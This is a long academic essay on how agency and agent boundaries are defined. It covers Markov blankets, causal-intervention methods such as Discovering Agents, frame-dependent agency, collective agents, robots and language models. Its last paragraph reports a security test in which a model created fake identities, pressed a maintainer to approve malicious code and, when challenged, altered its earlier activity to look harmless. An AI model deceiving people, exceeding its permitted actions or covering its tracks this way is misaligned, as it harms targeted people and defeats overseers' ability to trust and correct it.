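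Biehl's account is incomplete. It does not define goals, which he accepts that agents must have, and he notes that soap bubbles are entities by his standard but not agents. Two of his entities can share a past and then diverge while both exist, so he cannot always say uniquely what one of them perceives. The number of ways to divide a pattern grows so fast that the calculation is impractical for large systems without approximations. He does the calculation only for two pairs of two-state variables over three steps, which leaves open whether a glider counts as an entity.

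### Markov blankets

The best-known attempt to calculate boundaries comes from the *free energy principle*. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed this theory, according to which anything that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were inferring their state. Its supporters describe the boundary as a *Markov blanket*, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for a tool of statistical inference. If *x* stands for the internal variables, *y* for the external ones and *b* for those in between, then *b* is a Markov blanket if

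p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b).

In words, anyone who knows *b* learns nothing more about the inside from the outside, or the reverse. For variables with a joint normal distribution, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) shows that a blanket exists exactly when the entries linking internal to external variables are zero in the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix.

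Suppose the sugar outside a bacterium is high or low with equal probability. A receptor in the membrane is on when sugar is high and off when it is low, 90% of the time. A signalling molecule inside the cell is high when the receptor is on and low when it is off, also 90% of the time. The signal then matches the sugar 82% of the time, so the inside and outside of the cell are related. But when the receptor is on, the signal is high 90% of the time whether the sugar is high or low, because the receptor is a Markov blanket between the sugar and the signal.

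A biologist can make this blanket disappear without changing the bacterium. She might measure the receptor with a dye that shows the wrong state one time in ten. Or each influence might take one second to act, so that the result depends on when she takes her readings. For the delayed version, suppose the sugar stays the same from one second to the next nine times in ten. The table gives the chance that the signal is high when she has recorded the receptor as on.

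| What happens and what she records | If sugar is high | If sugar is low | Is the recorded receptor a blanket? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, accurate readings | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| No delay, receptor read through the dye | 89% | 50% | No |
| One-second delays, all three read together | 75% | 50% | No |
| One-second delays, signal read 1 second later | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| One-second delays, signal read 2 seconds later | 82% | 18% | No |

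In every row, sugar can affect the signal only through the receptor. In the third row, the signal reflects the receptor's state one second ago, and therefore the sugar two seconds ago. The receptor's present state does not fully reveal that earlier sugar. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) criticises the literature on the free energy principle for overlooking this kind of problem. The literature assumes that, under some conditions, a blanket arises where internal and external states have no direct connection. The paper traces this assumption to networks without loops, where a simple rule finds the blanket from the connections alone, and questions it using two standard models of systems out of equilibrium.

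The formula also does not show which blanket is the edge of the organism. If the signal controls a motor, then the signal separates the motor from the receptor just as the receptor separates the signal from the sugar. A biologist who puts the boundary at the membrane relies on her knowledge of membranes. Some authors reserve the term "Markov boundary" for the smallest set of variables that forms a blanket, but the biologist must still say which variables she wants to separate from the rest.

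### A boundary in the model or in the world

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues criticised the use of Markov blankets to find organisms. According to *The empire strikes back* (2021), they distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be the boundaries of things that exist. Scientists have good reasons to use Pearl blankets for inference, but Bruineberg and colleagues object when researchers rely on those reasons to claim that they have found Friston blankets. The bacterium illustrates their point, because its membrane is still there if the biologist reads her instruments a second later.

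*The empire strikes back* replies that the two kinds of blanket are the same mathematical idea, applied in one case to static inference and in the other to systems that change randomly over time. That may be right about the mathematics, but the delayed bacterium also changes over time, and has a blanket at some readings but not others.

A better defence is to use the receptor's whole history. If the biologist knows every state the receptor has been in, the sugar can add nothing to what she knows about the signal, and the timing of her readings no longer matters. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses such histories. It divides a system's variables into internal, boundary and external ones, and looks at the boundary variables' paths over time. But histories would not help the biologist whose dye is unreliable, because she never recorded the variable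 that separates the signal from the sugar.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts the distinction between Pearl and Friston blankets but denies that they are sharply separate. It argues that a blanket can usefully approximate a real boundary without being identical to it, and that the assumptions needed to find the blanket can be part of the explanation. This seems reasonable, provided someone can check the blanket against the boundary. For a cell, that would take an experiment on the membrane, which requires a way of finding the membrane without using the blanket.

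Raja and colleagues raise a different objection in "The Markov blanket trick". They argue that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket and so fall outside the theory. A candle flame, for example, constantly replaces its material and has no stable edge. Ramstead (2022) replies in *One person's modus ponens* that mathematicians have since proved that almost all systems have blankets "in the appropriate sense" as the number of their variables grows. He adds that this work relies on "soft" blankets, which do not completely separate the inside from the outside, and that such blankets may accommodate flames and other things whose material keeps changing.

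The reply protects the theory's scope, but if almost every sufficiently complicated system has a blanket, then finding one in a bacterium is no evidence that the bacterium is special. Ramstead can accept this because he wants a theory that applies very widely, but an enactivist who hoped that blankets would distinguish living things from other systems cannot accept it.

In *Laying Down a Forking Path* (2022), Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer reject the comparison between blankets and enactive boundaries altogether. They say supporters of the free energy principle confuse a Markov blanket with the activity by which a closed network distinguishes itself. A blanket is a statistical relation among variables, whereas closure concerns which processes need which others to continue. They also object that the theory assumes a system whose pattern of behaviour stays steady over time. An agent in their sense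 can change the constraints on its own interactions, and even which variables matter, so a description that starts from a fixed list of variables may not fit it for long.

Soft blankets and methods that follow boundary variables through time may weaken the second objection, but the first is harder to answer. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection* defines two objects as equivalent if, in the same surroundings, replacing the inside of the first with the inside of the second would not change the probabilities of the boundary's paths. Suppose an engineer replaced the chemist's vesicle with a battery-powered shell that never repaired itself from within, but whose boundary variables followed the same paths with the same probabilities. By this definition, the two would be equivalent. An enactivist would say that only the vesicle had a boundary of its own, but she would have to look inside to tell which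 one was the vesicle.

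## Finding agents by causal intervention

The engineer built her battery-powered shell to match the vesicle in given surroundings, so changing those surroundings might reveal a difference between them. Researchers can look for goals in a similar way, by changing the effects of a system's actions and seeing whether it then acts differently. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, turned this idea into a formal method. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, or rule for acting, if its actions affected the world differently.

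The idea comes from Dennett's description of agents as systems moved by reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects a profit, and it would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' calculation is based only on what a system actually does, so someone using it might conclude that the rock has the goal of keeping water back.

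### Adding mechanisms to a causal graph

A *causal graph* represents variables as points. It has an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first, while holding the rest fixed, changes the second.

In the main example of *Discovering Agents*, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse sometimes slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. Cheese lies in one of the two outer squares. The graph has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

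The graph would be the same for a clockwork mouse that always turned right. To tell the two mice apart, Kenton and colleagues give each of these *object-level* variables a partner called a *mechanism*, which sets how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness of the ice. At first, the mouse has a 75% chance of ending up on the square it chose. The mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and it is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy.

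An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. If she lifts the mouse into the left-hand square on a single trial, she changes its position but not the ice, and the mouse cannot prepare for this. If she makes the ice more slippery and keeps it that way for hundreds of trials, she changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about it. Kenton and colleagues need interventions of the second kind, because an agent can adapt only to changes it can discover. After the mouse has finished learning, the experimenter works out its policy from many trials.

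### How the procedure finds the mouse's goal

The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records what happens to the others. The table gives the mouse's chance of getting the cheese in each experiment, assuming it learns which choice is better.

| Experiment | Chance if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | What the mouse does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | 70% | 30% | Goes right |
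| Cheese now on the right only 10% of the time | 30% | 70% | Switches to left |
| Mouse now ends up where it chose only 25% of the time | 30% | 70% | Switches to left |
| Mouse gets cheese on half of all trials, wherever it is; the ice then changes | 50% | 50% | Keeps its policy |
| Ice sends the mouse to either side at random; the cheese then moves | 50% | 50% | Keeps its policy |

The mouse changes its policy when the cheese moves and when the ice changes, so the experimenter draws an arrow to the policy from each of those mechanisms. The last two experiments show which variable the mouse cares about for its own sake.

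In the fourth experiment, the mouse's position doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse no longer adapts to the ice. It therefore cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Nothing in the graph comes after the cheese, so the experimenter has no further link to cut. In the fifth, the mouse's choice doesn't affect where it ends up, and the mouse no longer adapts to the cheese's location. This suggests that it had been adapting because of what its choice could achieve.

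The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the policy is therefore *terminal*, meaning it remains when the first variable has no further effects and disappears when the second has none. The procedure labels the variable at the start of a terminal arrow a *utility*, or goal, and the one at the end a *decision*. It assigns decisions and goals to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them. For the clockwork mouse, no arrow leads to the policy, so the procedure finds no agent.

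### What the procedure takes for granted

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions:

1. Each agent can affect its own goals by its decisions, and a connected group of decisions and goals belongs to one agent only.
2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent adopts the best policy available to it, given what the other agents do.
3. An agent that has several equally good policies always picks among them in the same order of preference.
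4. Only decisions have mechanisms to which terminal arrows lead.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in whatever way she likes, as long as the dependence involves no chance.

Real mice don't always find the best policy, and few experimenters have as much control as the fifth assumption requires. The third assumption explains why the mouse keeps its policy in the last two experiments. A mouse that changed sides when the choice made no difference to it could mislead the experimenter.

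The fourth assumption, which matters most to the dispute about agents, is that only an agent's decision can respond in the way the procedure tests for. The proof therefore shows that the procedure can sort rational agents from everything else if only rational agents respond in that way. It doesn't show that whatever responds in that way is an agent, which is the claim an enactivist would dispute.

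Kenton and colleagues also describe a case that breaks the first assumption. A person and a robot make separate decisions but share a goal, and the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent because it tells agents apart by their goals, not by their bodies. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to correct it.

### Two meanings of "mechanism"

In this method, a mechanism is a variable that sets how another variable behaves. It can represent any dependence, such as the slipperiness of ice or an experimenter's habit of hiding cheese on the right, and it does not have to regenerate anything. When enactivists look for the mechanism behind an agent's behaviour, they are looking for an organisation that maintains itself. *A Matter of Time* (2026) adds that the constraints in such an organisation act, decay and form again, each on its own timescale.

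Suppose a heating controller learns from experience how to keep a room at 20 °C. A technician then replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room when switched on. After a few nights, the controller learns to leave the unit off in cold weather. It would adapt again if the householder lowered the target to 15 °C, but not if its switch were disconnected, because it then couldn't learn which switch setting was better. The controller passes the causal test but fails the enactive one because, like any thermostat, it doesn't maintain itself.

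A bacterium could meet the enactive conditions but fail the causal test. Suppose it steers by metabolism-based chemotaxis, meaning that it responds to how well its metabolism is running. If a chemist altered the cell so that sugar poisoned it, it would begin to avoid sugar, much as the mouse switched sides when the cheese moved. If she also held the cell in place and varied the sugar around it herself, its response to rising sugar would still depend on whether sugar fed or poisoned it, even though that response no longer affected how much sugar it met. The mouse stopped adapting once its choices made no difference, but the bacterium would not, so the procedure would not label its swimming a decision.

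Kenton and colleagues treat a thermostat as a borderline case. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Similarly, they say that a program that learns by trial and error and then stops learning is generally not an agent, but its training process is. By this reasoning, the bacterium together with the natural selection that shaped it would probably qualify too.

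Kenton and colleagues stress that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Gambarotto and Mossio would call a thermostat's purpose extrinsic, like a corkscrew's. The two groups agree about the thermostat's causal history but disagree about whether to count its designers as part of the agent.

### How the choice of variables changes the answer

A modeller has to choose her variables before using the procedure, and Kenton and colleagues say that the labels "decision" and "utility" are relative to this choice. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and the thermometer then gives correct or incorrect readings.

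| Variables in the model | What the procedure labels a decision | What it labels the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

They deny that the first two rows contradict each other, because the thermometer's mechanism means something different in each. In the first, it is the way the factory turns a blueprint into a thermometer. In the second, it is whatever determines which thermometers exist, including the designer's work. The label in the second modeller's graph only marks where the designer's decision first appears, so the modeller need not believe that a thermometer decides anything. All three models also contain evidence of an agent, so the example does not show that the choice of variables determines whether an agent is present.

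MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) give a more troubling example in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Two of them had worked on *Discovering Agents*, and they object that the earlier paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example, a mouse can see the cheese and walks towards it. If a modeller represents the cheese's location as an ordinary variable and includes no mechanisms, the procedure finds no agent. If she adds mechanisms to essentially the same model, it finds one.

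Kenton and colleagues give some guidance by treating a mechanism as something that stays the same over many trials. But then what counts as a mechanism depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose a shopkeeper resets her prices every morning according to her costs. If a trial is one sale, she adopts a new policy every day, but if a trial is one day, she may follow the same policy for years.

To avoid the problem, MacDermott and colleagues do without mechanisms and measure how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69. These scores also depend on the choice of variables. If the observer treats a system's own actions as its goal, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score.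 They therefore recommend treating the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goals. On this view, choosing variables badly reduces what an observer learns about the mouse's goals but doesn't affect the goals themselves.

Two choices of variables can also both be right. In an *actor-critic* program, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The actor aims for a high prediction and the critic for an accurate one, so neither aims at the reward itself. A detailed graph contains two agents with these aims, while a coarser graph that leaves out the critic contains one agent that seeks reward.

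Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out that this earlier work gave no argument for accepting the coarser graph, and they supply one. The coarser graph is a valid *abstraction* of the detailed one, meaning it leaves out detail but still represents the causal relations faithfully, so interventions in the two graphs have consistent results. This limits the observer's choice of graph, because a coarse graph whose predictions conflict with those of the detailed graph is wrong, however convenient she finds it.

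### Four properties and four commitments

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) draw a much broader conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act. They take their account of agency largely from Barandiaran and colleagues but split the condition about norms in two, which gives them four properties. They argue that an observer must make a commitment before deciding whether a system has any one of these properties, and they call the four commitments together a *reference frame*.

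| Property | What the observer must settle first | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings | Where the boundary lies | A person holding a stick, with the stick inside or outside the boundary |
| Source of action: the system originates what it does | Which causal variables to include | Kenton and colleagues' procedure, whose results depend on the variables |
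| Normativity: the system has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20 °C, as if that were its goal |
| Adaptivity: the system adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of the goal | Which changes in behaviour count | A rule that gives different outputs for different inputs but never changes itself |

A Markov blanket is one possible boundary. For programs, Abel and colleagues cite Nan Jiang's analysis of a learning algorithm that processes its observations with a neural network. One can include in the agent the whole network and its source of random numbers, or only the last few layers. Jiang showed that this choice affects important quantities, including which policy is optimal.

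Abel and colleagues describe the commitments as arbitrary. Because a system must have all four properties to be an agent, they conclude that its agency is relative to a frame. They expect this to hold for other definitions of agency. They present the argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

### From many plausible boundaries to an arbitrary choice

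Something can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger is at rest relative to her train and moving relative to the platform, and both statements are true whichever frame anyone prefers. A choice between frames is arbitrary only if the question at hand gives no reason to favour one of them. Abel and colleagues show that observers have to make choices, but they need a further argument to show that those choices are arbitrary.

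The stick is a good test because enactivists think a living body sets its own boundary. If the person puts the stick down, her metabolism continues and the stick stays as it was, so the stick is not part of the closed network of her metabolism. A network of habits, however, could include a blind man's cane, because his habit of walking with a cane would fade without one, and he may replace the cane whenever it breaks. The observer chooses which network to ask about, but whether the stick or cane belongs to that network depends on what keeps it going.

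The test for closure needs its own frame, as Abel and colleagues could point out, but experiments can still show that a list of processes is bad. That would be impossible if every list were equally good. A few cases still require an arbitrary choice, such as whether to count a glider as surviving a disturbance lasting one update.

They also say that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone, and the enactive reply is not enough on its own to answer this point. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) treats how a system determines its own boundary and how it initiates an action as separate problems, so solving the first does not automatically solve the second.

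On the source of action, Abel and colleagues claim only that in some cases one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another does not. If a modeller leaves out both the mouse's position and the cheese, the procedure finds no agent, because the model contains nothing that the mouse could be trying to affect. But the fuller model explains why the mouse switches sides, which is a reason to prefer it. MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example supports the claim better, because the variables in its two models represent much the same facts. Even so, that example may only reveal a defect in one procedure.

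The argument about goals relies on the same point as McGregor and colleagues' "doom" environment, that some goals are consistent with anything a system does. Abel and colleagues say, for instance, that one could credit a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also cite work suggesting that intervention can narrow the possibilities. If people changed their minds about what rocks look like, the rock would do nothing about it. Jørgensen and colleagues call something a *non-trivial* agent only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances, which excludes the rock and the broken thermostat. Interventions may leave some questions open, such as whether the mouse wants the cheese or only its smell, but further experiments could distinguish these two goals.

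A system can be called adaptive because its outputs change or because the rule that produces them changes. The shopkeeper changes her prices every day but always sets them in the same way. An observer who asks whether she is adaptive has to say which sense they mean, but the answer in either sense is a fact about the shopkeeper.

Abel and colleagues end by asking which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve. If any such principle is defensible, the choice of frame is not arbitrary. Their central claim, that any *measurement* of agency needs a frame, would still hold. But it is much closer to the claim that observers select systems than to the claim that there is no fact about agents without an observer.

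Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to their paper. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) cites it alongside *Discovering Agents* as part of a growing literature on agency in AI. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accepts that statements about agency are "always relative to a description", yet still calculates agency exactly in a small simulated world. It defines agency there by whether a system's actions make a stable difference to what happens, without reference to goals. An observer in that world chooses the description, but the result of the calculation may still surprise her.

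Abel and colleagues' argument is strongest for the programs they study. Nothing in a learning algorithm maintains a boundary around the last few layers of its network, so a programmer can usually put the boundary wherever it suits her purpose. An enactivist could accept this and conclude that the program is not an agent, though someone who uses "agent" in Dennett's sense need not agree.

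## Groups, robots and language models as test cases

A programmer can draw the boundary of a learning algorithm almost anywhere, and the same seems true of a flock of birds, a company, or a person with a phone. Enactivists have tested such systems against the three conditions of agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Some of their disagreements arise because they use the same name for different systems.

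### Flocks, colonies and cells

Every member of a football team is an agent, but that doesn't settle whether the team is one too. In *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, Stapleton and Froese (2015) use the term "collective agency" only when both the parts and the whole meet the conditions for agency. A set of computer programs that negotiate with one another doesn't qualify, because neither the programs nor the set separates itself from its surroundings or acts to meet its own needs.

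In a 1987 simulation, Craig Reynolds produced flocking from three rules: avoid collisions, match the velocity of neighbours, and steer towards the middle of the flock. Stapleton and Froese think that a flock largely moves itself, but they leave open whether it is an individual. They doubt that it has norms, because a flock exists whenever the birds follow the rules and stops existing when they don't. It therefore has no intermediate state in which it is in trouble but could still save itself, and to regulate itself it would have to change the rules that make it a flock.

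This argument would also imply that cells don't regulate themselves, since a cell doesn't change the laws of chemistry when it does so. A flock could likewise stretch, split and close up again while every bird followed the same three rules. A better reason for doubt is that each bird probably moves closer to the others because the middle of the flock is safer for that bird. That is a fact about the birds, whereas whether the flock counts as an individual depends partly on which processes the observer lists. A biologist who lists the birds' metabolisms will find that they continue without the flock. If she lists only acts of matching velocity, she will find that they form a loop, because each stops when the others stop.

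An ant colony is a stronger candidate. Its workers cannot survive in isolation, its members recognise one another by chemical markers, and new offspring take over particular jobs. The food supply and nest temperature result from what all the ants do and in turn change what each ant does. This feedback keeps the colony within the range of conditions it can survive. Stapleton and Froese consider such colonies the clearest example of collective agency. Their one reservation is that a colony moves to a new nest only because every ant walks there. This seems a weak objection, since none of the three conditions requires a single connected body.

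The cells of a human body raise the opposite problem, because the body may control them too tightly. It can even cause some of them to destroy themselves. Stapleton and Froese ask whether the body "confiscates" a cell's agency, but they also point out that from the cell's position the body is just a restrictive environment. The 2009 definition allows for both views, because it makes a system an agent only for a particular interaction. A cell may be an agent when it takes up sugar but not when it kills itself for the body's benefit.

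A collective agent need not have a point of view. Stapleton and Froese describe a later version of the perceptual crossing experiment, in which the experimenters asked partners to help each other find one another over 15 trials. Trials in which both partners clicked correctly were more common than trials in which only one did, and both often clicked within a few seconds of each other. Partners tended to report the clearest sense of the other person after both had clicked correctly. Stapleton and Froese infer that partners can share a perspective, but not that the pair becomes a new subject, since each partner keeps their own point of view. They think a subject needs a specialised part that monitors and regulates the rest, as the nervous system does in animals, and that such a part would be hard to sustain in a social group.

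Companies and countries outlast their members, and the law treats many of them as individuals. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reviews an older dispute about companies. The philosopher Peter French argued that a company's organisational chart and decision-making rules turn the acts of individuals into acts of the company. Manuel Velasquez replied that only individuals really have intentions, and that people can at most speak *as if* a company had them. They may do so because its behaviour resembles a person's, or because a law requires everyone to treat it that way.

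The legal declaration is unusual because the observers' decision creates the fact. If a country's law did not recognise firms, no experiment on a firm could show that it was a legal agent there. But a legislature can give this status to a firm that would fail the test for closure, so legal agency differs from agency in the enactive sense. Fourie wants to keep legal and moral agency separate for AI systems too, so that lawyers can consider legal agency without presupposing moral agency.

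### Does an agent have to be alive?

In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) argues that a person and a device can together form one autonomous agent, and that some groups are agents, although neither the pair nor the group is itself alive. One of her reasons is that neither the three conditions nor Varela's concept of autonomy requires life.

Tomczyk also relies on examples, such as a person solving a problem with a computer program. Each of the user's steps depends on what the program has just displayed, and each of the program's steps depends on what the user has just entered. Tomczyk treats the two as a single system that sets its own boundary, starts its own activity and pursues something of value to it. She grants that the human part alone is responsible for all this, but says that its location within the system is irrelevant to this conception of agency.

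Where the self-maintenance is located matters more than Tomczyk allows. A woman in a raincoat is also a system with one part that maintains itself, and nobody concludes that she and the coat form a new agent. Tomczyk therefore has to rely on the back-and-forth between person and program, but mutual influence is not closure, since the person's metabolism would continue without the program. An observer who listed only the steps of the calculation would find a loop, because neither party can take the next step without the other. But this loop does nothing to keep itself going. It succeeds by ending when the two find the answer, whereas a cell that stopped metabolising once it reached sugar would be dead.

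Tomczyk accepts Cummins's point that observers may draw different boundaries. Her decision to look at the problem-solving task is therefore legitimate, but the organisation of the system she chose still counts against calling it an agent.

The systems theorist John Mingers objects that a group does not produce its members, who can leave it or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had avoided this difficulty by treating acts of communication, not people, as the components of a social system, so that messages produce further messages. Mingers complains that Luhmann never explains how messages arise from people. The complaint is fair, but it does not rule out closure. A network of messages could need people without producing them, just as the chemist's vesicle needs lamplight that it does not produce.

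It is less clear what a network of messages could need. Tomczyk borrows an example from the social theorist Dave Elder-Vass, a queue whose members make newcomers wait their turn. She says the queue itself produces this norm, though she admits that a queue has no obvious goal. People usually know the rule from earlier queues, so the norm more likely belongs to the wider society. A club that rewrote its rules to avoid breaking up would be a better example.

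Even if both kinds of example succeeded, they would show only that an agent can have lifeless parts or be something other than an organism. Tomczyk herself says that the living components ensure these systems meet the conditions. She leaves open the possibility that a machine with no living parts could be an agent.

### Robots that keep themselves going

*The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) starts from two principles for building artificial agents that the cognitive scientists Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke proposed in 2009. The first is that engineers should create the conditions in which a system generates and sustains its own identity under precarious circumstances. The second is that the system should be *adaptive*, regulating its interaction with the environment to avoid situations that would destroy it. The principles respond to a practical problem for robots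 in a changing world, which have to pick out what is relevant from everything they know but cannot search through all of it every time. Kiverstein and colleagues think organisms escape this problem because their needs already make some things matter to them.

Ordinary robots follow neither principle. Stapleton and Froese say that an observer defines such a robot's boundaries, people design what it does, and an outsider decides whether it has succeeded, so its goals are its designer's.

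A goal's origin is not enough to prove this charge. Natural selection gave the bacterium its sugar receptor, yet enactivists do not say that the bacterium's goals belong to natural selection. Stapleton and Froese make a stronger point when they add that the robot's existence as an agent does not directly depend on what it does.

Some household robots weaken that point. A robotic vacuum cleaner that returns to its charging station needs charge to drive, has to drive to dock, and has to dock to charge. Each process would run down without the others. When the battery is low, the robot changes course, which keeps all three going. Taken literally, the 2009 definition seems to include this robot.

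Most enactivists would surely object that the machine did not make its motor and cannot replace it. This objection follows from Froese and Ziemke's first principle, which requires a system to generate its identity as well as sustain it. An observer who tracks only the flow of energy finds a small closed loop. If she also tracks the wear and repair of parts, she finds that the loop relies on a structure it does not renew. These two descriptions are compatible. The remaining dispute is about how much of itself a system must renew to be an agent, which depends on the definition of agency rather than on what the observer includes.

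Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have struggled to build robots that physically produce themselves. In 2003, Di Paolo suggested instead building robots whose patterns of movement, like the habits in Egbert's simulation, sustain themselves and so give rise to norms.

An observer can also model a system as if it had a point of view when it has none. Two pendulums that influence each other can synchronise, and a modeller can describe each as inferring the state of the other. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "only a description", because a pendulum cannot actively change its relation to its surroundings. They contrast pendulums with systems that select actions by their expected consequences, such as a simulated bacterium that learned to climb a chemical gradient. They hope that the mathematics of the free energy principle can represent adaptivity by modelling this kind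 of selection. But a program can select actions this way even if its continued existence does not depend on them, so such a model does not show that the system is precarious.

### Which system is the language model?

A large language model takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece is. A program picks one piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During training, engineers use a measure of error to adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers. These then stay fixed while people use the model.

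In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions and conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. They say it is "difficult to tell" what the system is. It could be the text being processed, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever the calculation is about.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that the model fails the individuality condition because its own activity does not produce it. People maintain it, and writing a reply does not alter it. They argue that it also fails the normativity condition because its trainers supply the measure of error and nothing it does puts it at risk. As a symptom, they mention that a model can often find its own mistake when asked but does not notice it otherwise. This is weak evidence because, as they note, developers now build such checks into models that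 reason in writing, and even a model that caught every mistake would not depend on being right for its continued existence.

Barandiaran and Almendros are less definite about interactional asymmetry. On its own, a language model only reacts to a prompt. But each piece of text it produces becomes part of its next input, and engineers add stored notes, planning methods, software tools and other copies of the model that check its work. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself by notes and photographs. They conclude that these additions can make a model less reactive.

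Their statement that the model has no internal state is true of the trained model, but a running conversation does have a state, because the text so far affects every later reply. The answer about asymmetry therefore depends on whether one judges the trained model or the running conversation.

| System | What changes as it runs | What keeps it going | Which conditions it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
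| Trained model | Nothing, since its parameters are fixed | The people who store and run it | None |
| Running conversation | The text, and so the later replies | The user's messages and a program that keeps calling the model | Asymmetry, to a small extent |
| Model with notes and tools | Its notes, and any files or websites it can alter | A program that keeps calling the model until the task ends | Asymmetry, to a greater extent |
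| Model together with its user | The text and the user's habits | The user's own body, and the people who run the model | The user meets all three without the model |

Redrawing the boundary around the software affects only asymmetry. None of the systems in the first three rows has to act to keep its processes from running down. A conversation is like the joint calculation in this respect, since the model is trained to mark the end of its reply, and the process then stops. The pause between messages does not by itself disqualify the conversation. A lizard that plays dead also stops acting for a while, but its metabolism continues and will fail if the lizard never eats again.

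### A conversation with one agent in it

Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, examine the model together with its user. In what enactivists call *participatory sense-making*, two agents make sense of something together and their interaction develops a pattern that neither controls. This requires two autonomous agents, so Cuffari and colleagues deny that anyone can do it with a language model. They also reject the idea that the model is just another tool, because people converse with it. They propose the term *susceptive sense-making* for an interaction in which one party takes up and carries all the meaning. Here that party is the user, who alone has a body, a history and something at stake.

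They cite evidence that users do extra work to keep such conversations going. In one study of chat logs, users who said they were about to send files got a long answer before they could send them, and learned to guard against this. In another, ChatGPT 3.5 did not clarify and follow up as expert human listeners did. These findings concern particular products, most of them old. A model that waited for the files would save its user this work but would not thereby be an agent, and an inattentive friend can cause the same trouble. The argument that models are not language agents therefore rests on the three conditions, not on these studies.

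Cuffari and colleagues are more persuasive about friction in conversation. A friend who keeps hearing about the same problem may get tired or worried, and that resistance comes from the friend's own life. A chatbot can disagree too, but its developers can make it more or less agreeable, and it has no needs that the conversation could frustrate.

In the perceptual crossing experiment, Ann stayed in contact with Ben because he responded to her and his lure did not. A chatbot also responds, so this criterion would group it with Ben rather than with the lure. To exclude the chatbot, Cuffari and colleagues must also require that the responder have something at stake, which nobody can establish by reading the conversation.

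Tomczyk's reasoning would make the user and the model a single agent, whereas Cuffari and colleagues find one agent and a machine, but they would agree that the needs are the user's. The example that comes closest to a larger system is a program that completes a writer's sentences as she types. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that she may accept words she did not write as her own. They call this *midtended* agency because the intention forms partly between her and the machine. Any explanation of how the text came about has to include both. But she can go on writing if the program fails, and the program is no worse off if she leaves and it has no text to finish.

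### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

On an as-if account, a system counts as an agent as long as it behaves as a rational agent would. Here too, the answer depends on which system one judges. If someone asks a model with web access to find a cheap computer monitor, attributing that goal to the model helps predict which pages it will open. The same attribution is useless in the next conversation, where someone wants a poem. The best candidate for as-if agency is therefore the model at work on a particular task, not the trained model.

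Barandiaran and Almendros thought it too early to say whether models could operate even "as if" they were agents. On the tests they cite, models scored far below people, and errors accumulated when nobody corrected them. More recent evidence favours the as-if description. Fourie describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In pursuit of its assigned goal, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to get one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie treats the incident as anecdotal evidence, but it is hard to describe without mentioning a goal.

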